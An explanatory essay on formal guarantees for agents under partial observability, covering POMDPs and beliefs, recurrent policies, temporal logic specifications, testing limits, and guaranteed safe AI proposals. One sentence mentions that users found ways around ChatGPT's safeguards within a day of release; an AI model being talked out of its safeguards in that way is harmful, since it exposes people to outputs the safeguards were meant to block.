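# Formal Guarantees and Learned Policies for Agents That Cannot See Their Full State

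## Agents that cannot see the whole state

A robot, a driverless car or an aircraft system usually has to choose its next action without knowing exactly what situation it is in. Its sensors are noisy, walls and other vehicles block its view, and its own movements do not always go as planned. The standard mathematical model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and it spread through artificial intelligence after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of its use in robotics: navigating with noisy sensors, handling objects whose position is uncertain, and avoiding collisions in autonomous vehicles.

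Whether anyone can prove that an agent will behave acceptably when it cannot see its full state depends partly on whether a candidate policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, already exists. Checking a given finite-memory policy against a safety requirement is tractable, but finding a correct policy from scratch is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Methods that search for policies by sampling scale well and often find good ones, but they do not guarantee correctness, as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) points out. Any such proof is about a model of the agent and its surroundings, so the model has to come first.

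### States, actions and observations

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always knows its state. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues use, it has four components:

- a finite set S of states, where a state fixes everything that matters for what can happen next;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
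- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

The model has the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This restricts the modeller less than it seems to, because the state can include any part of the past that matters.

A POMDP keeps all of this and adds two components:

- a finite set Ω of observations;
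- an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o when action a has led to state s′.

The values of O are the emission probabilities, which describe how often each true state produces each sensor reading. The model also needs an initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state. A run is a sequence of states, actions and observations. The agent sees only the actions and observations, which make up its history. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions, whereas a policy for an MDP can use the current state.

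Definitions vary slightly between communities. In Storm, a model checker that computes the probability that a model meets a requirement, each state has one fixed observation (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). The modeller can still represent a noisy sensor by including its latest reading in the state. Verification tools also attach labels such as "collision" or "exit" to states so that temporal logic formulas can refer to them. Rewards are optional in these tools.

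### The belief and its update

Histories grow without limit, and most of what they contain is of no further use. The belief condenses them. It is the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from the model and the history, so b(s) is the probability that the agent is now in state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

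The sum is a prediction that spreads the old probabilities over the states the action may lead to. Multiplying by the emission probability then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new values add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, but the agent stays put if the move would take it past either end of the corridor. The agent starts in one of the three non-goal cells with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal. It now assigns probabilities of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 to cells one, two and four. After it moves east again and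 still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although the two observations were identical, most of the probability is now on cell four, at the eastern end. If the agent is there, it must have started there, since it would otherwise have noticed the goal on the way.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history would tell the agent nothing more about the current state. One can thus treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, which is one source of the hardness results that come later. The most probable state alone is not enough, because it does not show how uncertain the agent is, and a lost agent may need to look for a landmark before it does anything else. The belief update also takes T and O as given. If they are wrong, the formula still returns a probability distribution, but not the true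 probabilities of the states.

### The junction example

The running example is a robot at a junction where a hazard lies on the left or the right, each with probability 0.5. The hazard does not move. The robot can take a sensor reading, pass on the left, or pass on the right. Each reading identifies the hazard's side correctly with probability 0.85, and errors are independent. The run ends when the robot passes left or right. The example adapts the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent listens at two doors, one with a tiger behind it, before opening one.

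Because the hazard stays where it is, the prediction step changes nothing and only the emission probabilities matter. Suppose the first reading indicates left. The belief in "left" becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second reading for left gives 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.970. A second reading for right would instead have brought the belief back to 0.5. In terms of odds, every reading for left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and every reading for right divides them by the same number. All that counts is therefore the lead k, the number of readings for one side minus the number for the other:

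belief in the leading side = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

| Lead | Belief that the hazard is on the leading side | Probability that it is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 0.0055 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |

Ten readings for left and eight for right give the robot the same belief as two for left and none for right. This depends largely on the readings having independent errors. If a reflection on a wet floor produced the same false reading every time, a second reading would add no information.

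Some questions can be answered by knowing only which states remain possible, without their exact probabilities. The belief support is the set of states to which a belief gives a probability above zero. *Revelations* (2024) gives the exact update rule, in which the support after action a and observation o contains every state that the agent can reach with positive probability from some state in the old support while taking a and observing o. Applying the rule requires knowing only which transitions and observations can occur. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, rely on this to track an agent's possible states without knowing the probabilities. The number of supports is also finite, at most 2ⁿ − 1 for n states, whereas there are infinitely many beliefs.

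The support records which states are possible but not how likely each one is. At the junction, the sensor can give either reading whichever side the hazard is on, so no reading rules out a side. The support is {left, right} before the first reading and stays the same when one side leads by four readings, or by forty, even though the belief in that side has risen from 0.5 to 0.999 and higher. Every pass still carries some probability of meeting the hazard. If the sensor never indicated left when the hazard was on the right, a single left reading would reduce the support to one state, with the hazard on the left.

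### Why a good policy needs memory

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must treat all places that look alike the same way. In an office building, for example, it makes the same turn at every similar-looking corner. Kaelbling and colleagues note that choosing randomly among actions helps somewhat, because deterministic rules of this kind tend to get trapped in loops. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a POMDP in which a policy is optimal for reaching a target state only if it has some memory or randomises.

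At the junction, randomising does not help. A robot that uses only its latest reading can do no better than pass after the first one, and it then meets the hazard with probability 0.15. Waiting for a lead of two reduces this to 0.030 and requires only a small counter that runs from two for left to two for right. A policy with a fixed, finite number of memory states is called a finite-state controller. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that, with the rewards they chose, the tiger problem has an optimal controller of this kind, which listens until one side leads by two. When they lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five and the controller grew accordingly. They also warn that there is no known bound on how large the best controller may be relative to the size of the problem.

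Memory can recover only information that appeared in earlier observations. Volk and colleagues show this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. If the players can see which kinds of fruit remain but not how much is left on each tree, their best probability of winning is still 0.631, the same as with a full view, because a policy can keep count. In a second version, someone steals fruit at random before the game begins. Counting then no longer reveals how much fruit is left, and the best probability of winning falls from 0.666 with a full view to 0.660 without one. The loss is small in this game, but the theory does not guarantee that it will be small in general.

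### Policies from reinforcement learning

Computing a belief requires the model, and for a real robot the model is often missing or too large to work with. Reinforcement learning does not require one. The agent acts, usually in a simulator at first, and receives a reward after each step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted.

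The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two main ways to learn a policy without a model. Value-based methods estimate the return from taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods directly change the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. Both kinds of method produce a learned policy, and both usually store what the agent has learned in a neural network.

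When the state is hidden, the network needs the history as its input. An early approach fed it the last few observations together. In 2015 Hausknecht and Stone replaced this stack with a recurrent layer, as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) recounts. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and at each step computes a new one from the old one, the last action and the new observation. The belief update similarly computes a new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. But training rewards only good actions, so the hidden state need not match the belief.

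Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on maze and hill-walking tasks for which they could compute or approximate the true belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the hidden state, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This mutual information rose during training, but fell for variables irrelevant to the task. Networks with higher mutual information also earned higher returns. So the networks learned to encode the relevant part of the belief, at least on these small benchmarks. This result is a statistical association across many histories, and it does not show how far the hidden state may be from the belief in any particular history.

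For a problem like the junction, *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear recurrent memory can reproduce the log-belief exactly if transitions are deterministic. With the belief update written in logarithms, multiplying by an emission probability becomes adding its logarithm. If the hazard does not move, each reading for left adds about 1.73 to the log-odds of "left", and each reading for right subtracts the same amount. Random transitions break the exact match because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. If transitions are nearly deterministic, a linear memory can still identify the true state, with an error that goes to zero as the randomness does.

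The memory may not need training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of their networks at its random initial values and trained only the layers around it. This cut the number of trainable parameters by 47 to 70 per cent, depending on the design. The agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps and mostly matched fully trained ones, with modest losses on a few tasks. However, the paper also cites earlier experiments in which agents with frozen memories failed at exact counting, which the junction requires.

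None of these networks comes with a proof. Carr and colleagues write that recurrent methods can produce high-quality policies given enough data, but do not guarantee safety during or after learning. In their experiments, trained agents still occasionally took unsafe actions when nothing blocked them at runtime.

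## What it means to satisfy a specification

Proving that an agent behaves acceptably requires an exact statement of acceptable behaviour, called a specification. Engineers often write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events may unfold over time. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic for reasoning about computer programs in 1977, and robotics researchers later adopted it. Even for a fixed formula, the claim that a policy "satisfies the specification" can mean different things, because some runs under the policy may satisfy the formula and others may not, the agent may be unable to tell which runs do, and a run may have no natural end.

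### Linear temporal logic

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe single runs. They start from atomic propositions, which are either true or false at each step, such as "hazard" or "exit". The usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine these, and four operators refer to time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that;
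- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step;
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "¬F ¬φ", meaning that φ never fails. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
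| Avoidance | G ¬hazard | The robot never meets the hazard |
| Reach-avoid | ¬hazard U exit | The robot reaches the exit and does not meet the hazard before then |
| Recurrence | G F dock | The robot is at its dock again and again, without end |
| Persistence | F G dock | From some step on, the robot stays at its dock |

The reach-avoid formula follows Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*. It places no restriction on what happens after the robot reaches the exit. For similar tasks, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, use the stricter form F exit ∧ G ¬hazard, which also forbids the hazard afterwards. Nesting the operators specifies an order of events. For example, F (A ∧ F B) requires a visit to A and then one to B.

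At the junction, "exit" becomes true when the robot passes on the free side, and "hazard" becomes true when it passes on the other side. LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite runs, so the model repeats the final state forever. A robot that has met the hazard can never reach the exit in this model, so F exit is enough to express "the robot passes safely".

### Safety and liveness

Suppose an observer can see the robot's true state. Once the robot meets the hazard, the run has violated G ¬hazard, and no later step can repair it. G ¬hazard is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. F exit is a liveness property, since a robot that has not reached the exit after a thousand steps might still reach it. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a liveness property as one that every finite sequence of steps can be extended to satisfy. Recurrence and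 persistence are also liveness properties.

The definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones that the model rules out. A junction robot that has met the hazard will never reach the exit, but F exit is still a liveness property, because only the layout of the junction prevents the robot from getting there.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Reach-avoid, for instance, splits into "no hazard before the exit" and F exit. One typically proves safety by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and liveness by showing that the agent keeps making progress towards the goal.

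A run violates a safety property at a definite step, but an agent that cannot see its full state may not notice. *Revelations* points out that even an infinite sequence of observations may not be enough to determine whether a run met its objective.

### Tracking progress with an automaton

A formula describes a whole run, but a policy chooses one action at a time. Algorithms connect the two with an automaton, a state machine that reads which propositions are true at each step and stores just enough information to determine whether the run satisfies the formula. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton.

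The automaton for G ¬hazard needs only two states. It starts in "clean" and stays there while "hazard" is false. The first time "hazard" is true, it moves to "violated" and stays there permanently. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton never leaves "clean".

Recurrence also needs only two states, one for steps at which the robot is at its dock and one for all other steps. *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments* (Sharan, 2014) gives automata for the common formulas, and its automaton for persistence uses the same two states. Only the acceptance condition differs. Recurrence requires the automaton to visit the "at the dock" state infinitely often, and persistence also requires it to visit the other state only finitely often.

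The next step is to combine the automaton with the POMDP. Each state of the resulting product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the POMDP and q is a state of the automaton. Whenever the POMDP enters a new state, the automaton reads the propositions that are true there, and its transition rule determines which state it enters next.

Suppose action a takes the POMDP from s to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The product then moves with the same probability from (s, q) to the pair of s′ and the automaton's next state, and it never moves to a pair of s′ and any other automaton state. With the automaton for G ¬hazard, for example, a step into the hazard always leads to a pair that contains "violated".

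The product keeps the POMDP's actions and observations. The original formula becomes a condition on which pairs of POMDP and automaton states the run visits infinitely often, so the same algorithm can handle many different formulas. However, the product is larger than the original model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, combine a grid world of 14,400 states with a three-state automaton and obtain a product with 43,200 states.

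In an ordinary MDP, the agent sees both the environment's state and the automaton's state. In a POMDP, the automaton reads the labels of hidden states, so the agent may not know which state the automaton is in. Suppose the junction robot returns to the junction after each pass and cannot feel the scrape left by contact with the hazard. Its first reading indicates left, so it passes on the right. It now assigns probability 0.85 to "hazard on the left, clean" and 0.15 to "hazard on the right, violated". Back at the junction, a second reading for left raises the probability of "clean" to 0.970. A reading of the hazard's position therefore also changes the probability that the robot has already violated its specification.

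The belief is therefore a distribution over pairs. A finite-state controller can act without computing this belief, because its only inputs are the observations. Sharan uses this fact to transfer a controller designed for the product to the original POMDP, keeping its memory states and its rules for choosing actions.

### True states, observations and beliefs

The syntax of LTL leaves open what the propositions refer to. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), for example, a proposition can be true of a state or of an observation. This choice greatly affects how useful a guarantee is.

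Safety requirements usually concern the true state. Zhou and colleagues define the satisfaction probability over the hidden paths that are compatible with the agent's actions and observations. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. Their model includes the true position, the image and the estimate, but only the true position determines whether the aircraft is unsafe.

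A formula about observations is easier to enforce because the agent can track the automaton's state itself. For example, a formula could require that the junction robot never pass on the side where its latest reading placed the hazard. A robot that takes one reading and passes on the opposite side satisfies this formula in every run, but still meets the hazard in 15 per cent of runs.

Formulas can also refer to probability distributions over states. *Linear inequality ltl (iltl)* (Kwon and Agha, 2004) introduced such a logic, iLTL, for Markov chains, which have no choice of actions. Its atomic propositions are linear inequalities on the distribution, such as a limit on a protocol's expected energy consumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) applies iLTL to the beliefs of a POMDP and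 also allows nonlinear functions. Each proposition is defined by a function f of the belief b and is true when f(b) > 0. One example formula is satisfied if, from some step on, the probability of being in an unsafe set stays below 0.1, or if the probability of being in a goal set stays above 0.8. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose beliefs satisfy the formula. Since the agent can compute its own belief, it always knows the state of the automaton. However, the product now has infinitely many states, one for every combination of a belief and an automaton state.

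For the junction, a belief formula might require the robot to pass only when its belief that the hazard is on the chosen side is below 0.01. A robot that waits for a lead of three has a belief of 0.0055 when it passes, so it satisfies the formula in every run, including the runs, about one in 183, in which it meets the hazard.

If the model is correct, the belief at the moment of passing equals the probability of failure given the readings so far, so a limit on the belief also limits the risk of that pass. But small risks add up over many passes. If the robot faces a hundred junctions with independent hazards and waits for a lead of three at each, it satisfies the belief formula every time but still has a 42 per cent chance of meeting at least one hazard.

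*Distribution Temporal Logic* (2013) allows propositions about both beliefs and hidden states in the same formula. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) uses such a logic and evaluates its formulas on sequences of pairs, each containing a hidden state and a belief. A designer can require both that the robot never meet the hazard and that it be nearly certain before it passes. The requirement on belief makes explicit that the robot needs to take readings.

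### How probable satisfaction must be

Once the model and the policy are fixed, a formula has a satisfaction probability. There are several common demands on it:

- almost-sure satisfaction: some policy satisfies the formula with probability one;
- limit-sure satisfaction: for every ε > 0, some policy satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε;
- threshold satisfaction: some policy satisfies it with at least a stated probability, such as 0.99.

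Sharan also lists positive satisfaction, which requires only a probability above zero. This is a weak requirement for a goal, but it is useful for checking whether unsafe behaviour is possible at all. An algorithm can decide some of these requirements but not others.

In a fully observable MDP, a target that the agent can reach limit-surely can also be reached almost surely. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where this does not hold. The agent receives no useful observations and has two actions, "wait" and "commit". Each time it waits in the first state, it may move to the second. Committing reaches the target from the second state but fails permanently from the first. Waiting longer before committing brings the probability of success closer to 1, but never to 1, because the agent can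 never be certain that it has left the first state.

Passing safely at the junction is limit-sure for the same reason. The robot can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one by waiting for a larger lead. But it is not almost-sure, because any robot that passes does so after finitely many readings, which never rule out either side.

| Policy | Probability of F exit | Probability of G ¬hazard | Average number of readings |
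|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at a lead of 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Pass at a lead of 2 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
| Pass at a lead of 3 | 0.9945 | 0.9945 | 4.2 |
| Pass at a lead of 4 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 5.7 |
| Never pass | 0 | 1 | No limit |

The last row shows the limiting policy as the required lead grows without bound. Each policy in the sequence is better than the one before, but in the limit the robot takes readings forever and never gets through. Asadi and colleagues observe the same in their example, where the limiting policy always waits. The last row also shows that a robot can satisfy an avoidance formula by standing still.

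A policy can satisfy a specification with probability one and still fail in some possible runs. If the readings alternated between left and right forever, a robot that waits until one side leads by three readings would never pass. Such a run is possible but has probability zero, so the robot passes almost surely.

A threshold of 0.99 requires a lead of three rather than two, which takes about 1.6 more readings on average. Asadi and colleagues note that the right threshold can be hard to choose because models contain simplifications and errors. The result may also depend on the exact probabilities in the model. If the sensor were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 85, a lead of three would give a satisfaction probability of 0.985 and miss the threshold, but a robot using the old model would still compute a belief of 0.9945. Chatterjee and colleagues value almost-sure guarantees partly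 because they are robust to such errors in the transition probabilities. The limit-sure result at the junction is also robust, since it holds for any sensor accuracy above one half.

### Deadlines and endless runs

An LTL formula contains no probabilities, so any probability threshold must be stated separately. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) includes the threshold in the formula. Scarbro and colleagues write their requirement for the taxiing aircraft as P≤p [F≤n unsafe], which means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most p. They call a system safe only if this holds under every policy, which is a much stronger requirement than that it hold under at least one. At the junction, a robot that waits for a lead of three keeps the probability of meeting the hazard below 0.01, but a robot that passes without taking a reading does not.

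A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. A run that hasn't reached the exit after ten steps has violated "exit within ten steps", and no later step can change that. The deadline also affects which policy is best. A robot that waits for a lead of three may need many readings if they conflict, and its probability of having passed safely exceeds 0.99 only once it has had time for 13 readings. A robot that takes exactly nine readings and avoids the side that most of them indicate passes safely with probability 0.994 and needs ten steps in total. With eight readings or fewer, no policy reaches 0.99.

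Finite-trace LTL, often written LTLf, applies to runs that end after any finite number of steps, rather than at a horizon fixed in advance. The operators are the same as in LTL, but G φ now means that φ holds until the run ends. Recurrence and persistence then become equivalent, because G F dock and F G dock both mean "the robot is at its dock at the last step". A patrol that must go on indefinitely therefore needs full LTL. For tasks that end, LTLf makes planning simpler because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the agent only has to reach an accepting state of the automaton once.

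The choice between finite and infinite runs matters even for the short task at the junction. If only finished runs count, every run includes a pass, and G ¬hazard means that the robot passed safely. On infinite runs, the same formula also accepts a robot that never passes.

Now suppose that after every pass the robot reaches another junction with a new, independent hazard, without end. If it waits for a lead of three at each junction, it will almost surely meet infinitely many hazards. If it instead waits for a lead of three at the first junction, four at the second, five at the third and so on, the risks shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and with probability 0.993 the robot never meets a hazard. It also satisfies F G ¬hazard almost surely, because with probability one it meets only finitely many hazards.

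To do this, the robot must count to ever larger numbers, which no finite-state controller can do. With a fixed amount of memory, the risk at each junction cannot fall below some positive value, so a robot that keeps passing will keep meeting hazards. *Revelations* describes a POMDP with the same structure, in which the agent succeeds almost surely by waiting longer in every round, but no finite-memory policy can succeed almost surely.

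## Why safety work values formal guarantees

Proving that a policy meets its specification takes a model, a formula and usually a lot of computation. A team could instead build the robot, run it many times and count the failures. The case for doing the extra work has four premises:

1. Some failures are too rare or too costly to find by testing.
2. Engineers can state the requirement as a set of acceptable runs.
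3. The model covers the real system, meaning that everything the real system can do appears as a run of the model.
4. A proof covers every run of that model.

Premises 2 to 4 together imply that the real system meets the requirement. Premise 1 is the reason testing would not establish this with less effort.

The argument changes slightly for an agent like the junction robot, whose requirement can only be a threshold on the satisfaction probability. The model must then be accurate about how likely each outcome is as well as which outcomes are possible, and the proof bounds the total probability of unacceptable runs.

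### How much testing can show

Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p after a clean record is the value at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

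| Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute | Lead that meets the bound in the junction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years | 8 |

In the model, a robot that waits for a lead of eight takes 11.4 readings on average and meets the hazard with probability 0.94 in a million per pass. Even if the model were exactly right, a test of three million passes would probably fail to confirm this, because the robot would meet the hazard 2.8 times on average and would have only a 6 per cent chance of avoiding it every time. A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate after n passes from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would have to keep testing. The team would have to start again after a change to the robot's software.

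The trials must also take place in the conditions where the system will be used. Three million passes on dry floors give no bound on the failure rate on wet ones. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They say one can conclude from this that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The conclusion is only probable because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of such a record. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if human drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them.

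Safety engineers can object that testing doesn't have to be naive. Testers can search for failures deliberately, run a simulator under randomly varied conditions, or test components separately and combine the results. If each of two redundant obstacle detectors fails at most once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million times. About 3,000 clean trials of each detector then provide much of the evidence that three million clean trials of the pair would.

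These methods reduce the number of trials, but each needs an assumption that the trials do not check. Two cameras facing the same glare will not fail independently. A simulator is a model, so a team that relies on one depends on premise 3 as much as a team that relies on a proof. Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for, because attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

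Premise 1 is therefore strong when the failure rate must be very low or when people will attack the system, but weak when the requirements are modest. If one failure in a hundred is acceptable and a failure does little damage, five hours of testing will usually take less work than a proof, and testing needs no model of the sensor.

### Requirements, models and proofs

Many of the things people want from an autonomous system have no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an agent that must never take an action likely to cause harm to a human. Specifying this formally requires definitions of harm and causation. They concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, although proposals for both exist. The usual reply is to define harm for one context at a time. "The robot does not touch the hazard" is precise and worth proving, but it leaves out most of what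 "harm" means, and even a precise formula can be wrong.

Choosing the formula takes expertise even for ordinary software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, an engineer has to decide which property matters (that items leave in the order they arrived, for example, or that no operation corrupts memory) and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing this expertise, but engineers do have to make these choices.

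Premise 3 is the most vulnerable, since every model leaves something out. The consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) complained that a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in one of the library's internal components. The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of it, but reviewers later found gaps that nobody had listed among the known limitations.

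Defenders of verification answer that a proof at least turns vague trust in the whole system into a list of assumptions that people can inspect one by one. Bhargavan (2026), writing for the developer of the cryptographic library in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, accepts that such a list must state exactly what the proof covers and what it takes for granted. Modellers can also err on the side of caution by letting the model do everything the real system can do and more. If every run of such a model is safe, so is every run of the real system. But an overly cautious model may contain unsafe runs that could never happen in the real system, so the proof can fail even when the real system is safe.

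Premise 4 faces an objection from the 1970s. Critics of program verification argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read and discuss it, whereas nobody would read the long, tedious proofs that programs need. Gavran (2026) revisits that debate in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI writes much of the code and makes it easier to verify. The modern answer is that a small program called a proof checker tests every step, so nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

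But a checker cannot test whether a theorem is worth proving. Tolmach and Klaus repeat a benchmark example in which an AI system had to translate a false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true. A claim about every run of a model is also trivially true if the model has no runs. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the model contains the failures they worry about, such as a run in which a careless robot meets the hazard.

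### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the argument to AI systems in general. Their paper has 17 authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it defines a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them;
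- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, but it can also be a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible. These requirements on the world model are extremely demanding for an AI system that acts in the open world.

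One argument for the proposal comes from the history of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison shows that theory can make engineering much safer. But bridge builders used approximate models and generous safety margins, not machine-checked proofs, so the comparison supports modelling in general more than it supports formal verification.

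*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the world model, arguing that a proof applies to symbols and that the physical systems and threats that matter most are too complex for anyone to model and measure in enough detail. One defender replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. No algorithm can verify arbitrary software, but engineers can choose to build software that can be verified. At the junction, a designer could replace the noisy sensor with one that never places the hazard on the wrong side, and the proof would no longer depend on adding up probabilities. This approach helps where someone controls the design, but not much with weather, pedestrians or adversaries.

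The same defender cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Such progress makes the verifier much more plausible, but it does not resolve the essay's main objection, which is to the world model.

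Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where the paper's lead author David Dalrymple worked, funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its theory projects were to define formal languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates, which others would later use to verify AI systems. The programme's stated aim is now for fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software, which may be ordinary programs, and the physical systems that software controls.

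ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several of the theory projects as closed, including one on the approach's core representation and one on the learning theory of AI safety. Those still active include a project at Oxford on formal certification of AI agents and one at Birmingham on certificates for temporal logic. The programme is also accepting funding applications in cybersecurity, where the model is easier to obtain than it is for a robot.

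### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest demonstration of AI-written proofs so far comes from software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work Anthropic did with the formal methods company Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash.

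A fuzz test contains a rough specification, because it calls a library in a particular way and checks that it doesn't crash. Claude's task was to prove that the library wouldn't crash on any input, not just those tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the exact property is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many for any amount of fuzzing to cover. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified the results.

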